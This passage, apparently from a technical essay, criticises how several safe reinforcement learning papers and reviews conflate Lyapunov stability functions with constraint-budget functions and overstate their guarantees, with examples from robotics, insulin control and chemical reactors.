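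Jeddi and colleagues turn this suggestion into a claim. They say that Lyapunov's method requires a function that "satisfies the stability properties" and that finding one is difficult. They then credit Chow and colleagues' linear program with overcoming "this challenge" in safe reinforcement learning. In context, "this challenge" means finding a stability function, so the claim is false. For example, a robot that circles through empty cells until a time-out at step 200 has no stability function, but the constant form of the auxiliary cost, d₀/200, still gives a valid L.

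Stability functions are hard to find because the designer usually doesn't know whether the policy is stable and needs V to show that it is. Chow and colleagues start with a policy they already know is within budget, so that policy's constraint cost D is already a valid Lyapunov function L. The linear program only distributes the unused budget.

A designer who already knew that a policy converged quickly enough could construct V just as directly. So the assumption of a safe baseline policy, not the linear program, removes the difficulty in the CMDP case.

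The hard part is therefore finding a safe policy rather than a function. Jeddi and colleagues note that in many complex real-world tasks nobody knows a safe policy in advance, which limits the use of Chow and colleagues' algorithm.

The auxiliary cost is the unused budget divided by the expected number of steps, so it is negative when the baseline policy exceeds the budget. With a budget of 5, an expected cost of 3 and 100 steps, the auxiliary cost is 0.02, and a new policy may exceed the baseline's estimate by that much in each state. If the baseline's expected cost is 8, the auxiliary cost is −0.03, and a new policy has to improve on the baseline by at least 0.03 in every state. The baseline itself fails this check, so there may be no policy that passes.

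Jeddi and colleagues don't have a safe baseline, so they train several neural networks to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a constraint violation. The agent then prefers actions with a low estimated risk. They report better performance and fewer violations on grid-world tasks with fixed and moving obstacles. But an estimated risk doesn't replace the missing assumption in the proof, because the networks can be wrong in situations that their training didn't cover.

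### Guarantees that get stronger in the retelling

Jeddi and colleagues also misdescribe what the auxiliary cost achieves. They correctly note that the set of policies that pass the check may not include an optimal policy. But they write that Chow and colleagues designed a function to address this by guaranteeing that the policies are feasible, meaning within budget. Feasibility was already guaranteed, since every policy that passes the check with a valid L is within budget.

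A few lines later, they write that the auxiliary cost should be as large as possible "to ensure the inclusion of the optimal policy", whereas Chow and colleagues only "hope to have a better chance" of including it.

Kushwaha and Biron's review contains a more serious example because it concerns safety itself. They warn that limits on expected cost are weaker than limits at every step, but later write of Lyapunov methods for CMDPs that "these methods can enforce hard safety at execution time".

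The mixed group they describe includes the safe policy iteration of Chow and colleagues, their later projection methods for continuous control, a shielding method by Huh and Yang, and a method by Cao and colleagues that corrects an agent's actions while it controls the cooling of a data centre. A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that fail. "Hard" may describe how strictly a shield applies its check, but it doesn't accurately describe what the check guarantees for a budget on expected cost.

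At the junction with a long and a short corridor, the robot would still hit the obstacle in one run out of six even if a layer enforced the check perfectly at every step. Kushwaha and Biron say that Huh and Yang's method also meets a probabilistic safety condition, up to a threshold. Chow and colleagues don't claim a provable safety guarantee for their projection methods.

Kushwaha and Biron's classification table is more precise than the sentence, because it lists "harder safety at execution" as an advantage of projection and shielding, and not of the CMDP methods as a class. The sentence is therefore best read as a true statement about filters that was applied to the whole group. A reader who sees only the sentence could still choose safe policy iteration for a machine that must never hit anyone.

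Kushwaha and Biron make a similar slip about a method by Du and colleagues, which trains one function to serve as both a Lyapunov and a barrier function. They write that it meets the system's constraints by "satisfying the CMDP cost constraint at each step". But the formula they give for training the function averages its changes over recorded data, so training on it doesn't establish that a condition holds at each step. For example, if the required average drop is 1, a drop of 3 in one step can make up for a rise of 1 in another.

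Kushwaha and Biron's summary of Chang and Gao is also too strong. Chang and Gao train a stability function under relaxed conditions that let it rise in some regions of the state space. Kushwaha and Biron say these violations don't affect stability if each region is small enough. That needs at least one more condition, because runs can get stuck in even a tiny region, as in the earlier example on the number line.

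The consequences are most serious where the review turns to medicine. Kushwaha and Biron write that safe reinforcement learning with Lyapunov functions guarantees that an insulin controller keeps blood glucose in a safe range, "effectively preventing adverse events". They don't specify the kind of Lyapunov function, and the choice matters:

- A constraint Lyapunov function could limit the average time that glucose spends outside the range.
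- A stability function could prove that glucose approaches a target level, but it could still drop dangerously low on the way.
- A level set or barrier function could prove that glucose stays within the range, if the model of the patient is accurate enough.

Only the last of these matches the sentence. Kushwaha and Biron do say in their conclusion that such guarantees depend on assumptions about the dynamics, the validity of the Lyapunov function and model uncertainty, but that caveat belongs next to the claim about patients.

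Zhang makes the opposite mistake and credits a stability function with preventing constraint violations. His method, SALVED, adds a learned Lyapunov function to SAVED, an existing planning method. At each step, the agent plans a few moves ahead, and the Lyapunov function estimates how good the final planned state is. A separate constraint, which SAVED also has, requires the planned states to avoid obstacles with at least a chosen probability.

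Zhang tested both methods on four simulated navigation tasks, one without obstacles and three with increasingly complex obstacles. SALVED completed the tasks more often and broke fewer constraints. Zhang attributes the lower risk of "catastrophic failures from constraint violations" to the stability guarantees. But the loss that trains the Lyapunov function has no term for obstacles, and a system can pass through an obstacle and still converge to its goal. The stability theory therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though the improvement may well be real.

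The stability guarantee is also incomplete. Zhang takes it from an earlier paper, where it holds only if the Lyapunov function has at least a certain weight in the plan. In his experiments, a weight of 1 made training numerically unstable, so he used much smaller values, such as 0.001. He doesn't show that these values meet the minimum. He also relies on a trained network's output decreasing along the system's path, and leaves convergence to the goal ("asymptotic stability") for future work.

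### Methods sorted by where the function enters

Kushwaha and Biron sort Lyapunov methods mainly by the function's role in the algorithm: a certificate, a constraint on the policy, or a signal during learning, for instance as part of the reward. Their detailed table lists the advantages and disadvantages of eleven classes but has no column for the property the function is used to prove.

This arrangement is useful for building a method, because it shows which part of the algorithm has to change. It is less useful for finding out what a finished system guarantees, so the table below adds that information for some of the classes.

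| Class in the review | Example | What the function is meant to limit or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Switching among controllers | Perkins and Barto | The system reaches its target |
| Learned model with a growing safe region | Berkenkamp and colleagues | The system stays in a region and converges |
| CMDP feasibility | Chow and colleagues | The expected total cost stays within a budget |
| Projection and shielding | Huh and Yang | A safety condition holds with a certain probability |
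| Self-learned Lyapunov functions | Chang and Gao | The system is stable, judged from sampled states |

The class of projection and shielding methods alone mixes several guarantees. It includes Huh and Yang's limit on a probability and Chow and colleagues' projections, which aim to limit an expected discounted cost. It also includes Cao and colleagues' cooling controller, which Kushwaha and Biron describe inconsistently. In the text of their 2025 version, they present it as a CMDP method, but in a table they write that it finds its safe set with "Lyapunov stability theory". Readers can't tell from this which guarantee the controller has.

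The notation adds to the problem. In the 2025 version, Kushwaha and Biron use the letter v for Berkenkamp and colleagues' stability function and, shortly afterwards, for the function that bounds cost in Chow and colleagues' method, and they call both a "Lyapunov function". They point out that Chow and colleagues work with a CMDP while most earlier authors had worked with equations for a physical system. Readers can learn from this that the models differ, but not that the conclusion has also changed, from stability to a bound on cost.

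The same version has a table of safe reinforcement learning methods "with Lyapunov functions" that includes a study of Lyapunov exponents. A Lyapunov exponent is a different concept named after the same mathematician, and it measures how quickly two runs that start close together move apart. It doesn't require finding a function that decreases, and its value doesn't certify a budget or a safe region.

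Another entry probably belongs with Neely's virtual queues. Kumar and colleagues add "drift and penalty" terms to the training of several agents that share out computing tasks among vehicles. In Neely's work, such terms keep a queue short. Kushwaha and Biron write that the drift term stabilises the agents' learning and coordination. If Kumar and colleagues use the term as Neely does, it stabilises a backlog of waiting tasks but doesn't guarantee that the learning process or the vehicles' movement is stable.

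Grouping by role can also make different research problems look like one. Kushwaha and Biron list the need for an initial safe policy or safe region as an open problem, citing Berkenkamp and colleagues alongside Chow and colleagues. But Berkenkamp and colleagues need a policy that stabilises the system near the target, while Chow and colleagues need one that keeps constraint cost within budget. A policy of not moving may keep a robot within its collision budget, but it won't keep an inverted pendulum upright. A solution to one problem may therefore not help with the other.

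In their chapter on combined methods, Kushwaha and Biron use a simpler division, in which Lyapunov functions provide stability and barrier functions make the system respect its constraints. This fits most of control theory, but not Chow and colleagues' L, which is called a Lyapunov function but is used to enforce constraints. Someone who learned the terms from that chapter would expect L to prove convergence and would look for constraint methods under "barrier".

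### "Safe" as another word for "stable"

Some authors define safety so that it includes stability. In their abstract, Kushwaha and Biron describe safety as both stability and constraint satisfaction, during training and use. Zhang writes that a safe control system can stay in the safe region and "converge to the region of attraction". These definitions are legitimate, but they require more than a CMDP method provides. By Kushwaha and Biron's definition, a robot that circles forever without incurring any constraint cost isn't fully safe, although it satisfies every condition that Chow and colleagues impose.

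The risk of confusion is greater when a paper about stability has "safe" in its title. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a method for controlling a chemical reactor. Its constraints require the Lyapunov function to be positive and not to increase over time, but to someone who knows the CMDP literature, "Lyapunov-based constraints" suggests a cost budget. Both "safe" and "constraint" therefore mean something different here than in that literature. Han and colleagues similarly change the meaning of "CMDP" when they use it for a limit on the expected cost at each step.

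Neto and colleagues obtain their function by negating the agent's value function, which in their case is the expected total future reward. If the reward at each step is minus the squared distance from the desired operating point, the negated value function is the expected total of future squared distances. This is a reasonable candidate for a stability function when there is no discounting or noise.

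They added the conditions to four standard learning algorithms and compared each with its unmodified version and with a conventional controller that plans ahead using a model of the reactor. They report that the conditions gave consistently higher rewards, less overshoot and less variation. Less overshoot makes a reactor safer. But these results are experimental, and there are two reasons the conditions don't amount to a proof of stability.

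One reason is that a function that never increases shows at most that the system stays in a region. The other is that the algorithm is still learning the function the conditions apply to, so training can satisfy them by changing the function's estimates instead of the reactor's behaviour. With discounting, the correct function can rise even in a stable system, as it does for the cart, and forcing a learned function to fall there would make it less accurate.

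Calling a stability method "safe" is easier to defend for an unstable reactor than for a robot among obstacles, because a reactor that drifts away from its operating point may overheat. But stability doesn't guarantee a safe temperature, since the temperature could exceed a safe maximum before the reactor settles. Neto and colleagues' abstract describes conditions that favour settling and doesn't mention a temperature limit or a cost budget, so the paper's title is ambiguous but not false.

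### Authors who keep the meanings apart

Several authors avoid the confusion by saying what their Lyapunov function establishes when they use the term. Han et al. and Berkenkamp et al. both distinguish stability from constraints on expected cost. Chow et al. define "safe" only as keeping the constraint cost within budget, so readers who notice the definition will know that "safe" doesn't mean "stable" in their theorems.

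Prajna uses separate names, "Lyapunov function" for stability and "barrier certificate" for safety, which makes it much harder to mistake a limit on risk for a proof of convergence. But "barrier certificate" doesn't cover budgets on expected total cost, where "Lyapunov function" is still the usual name in reinforcement learning.
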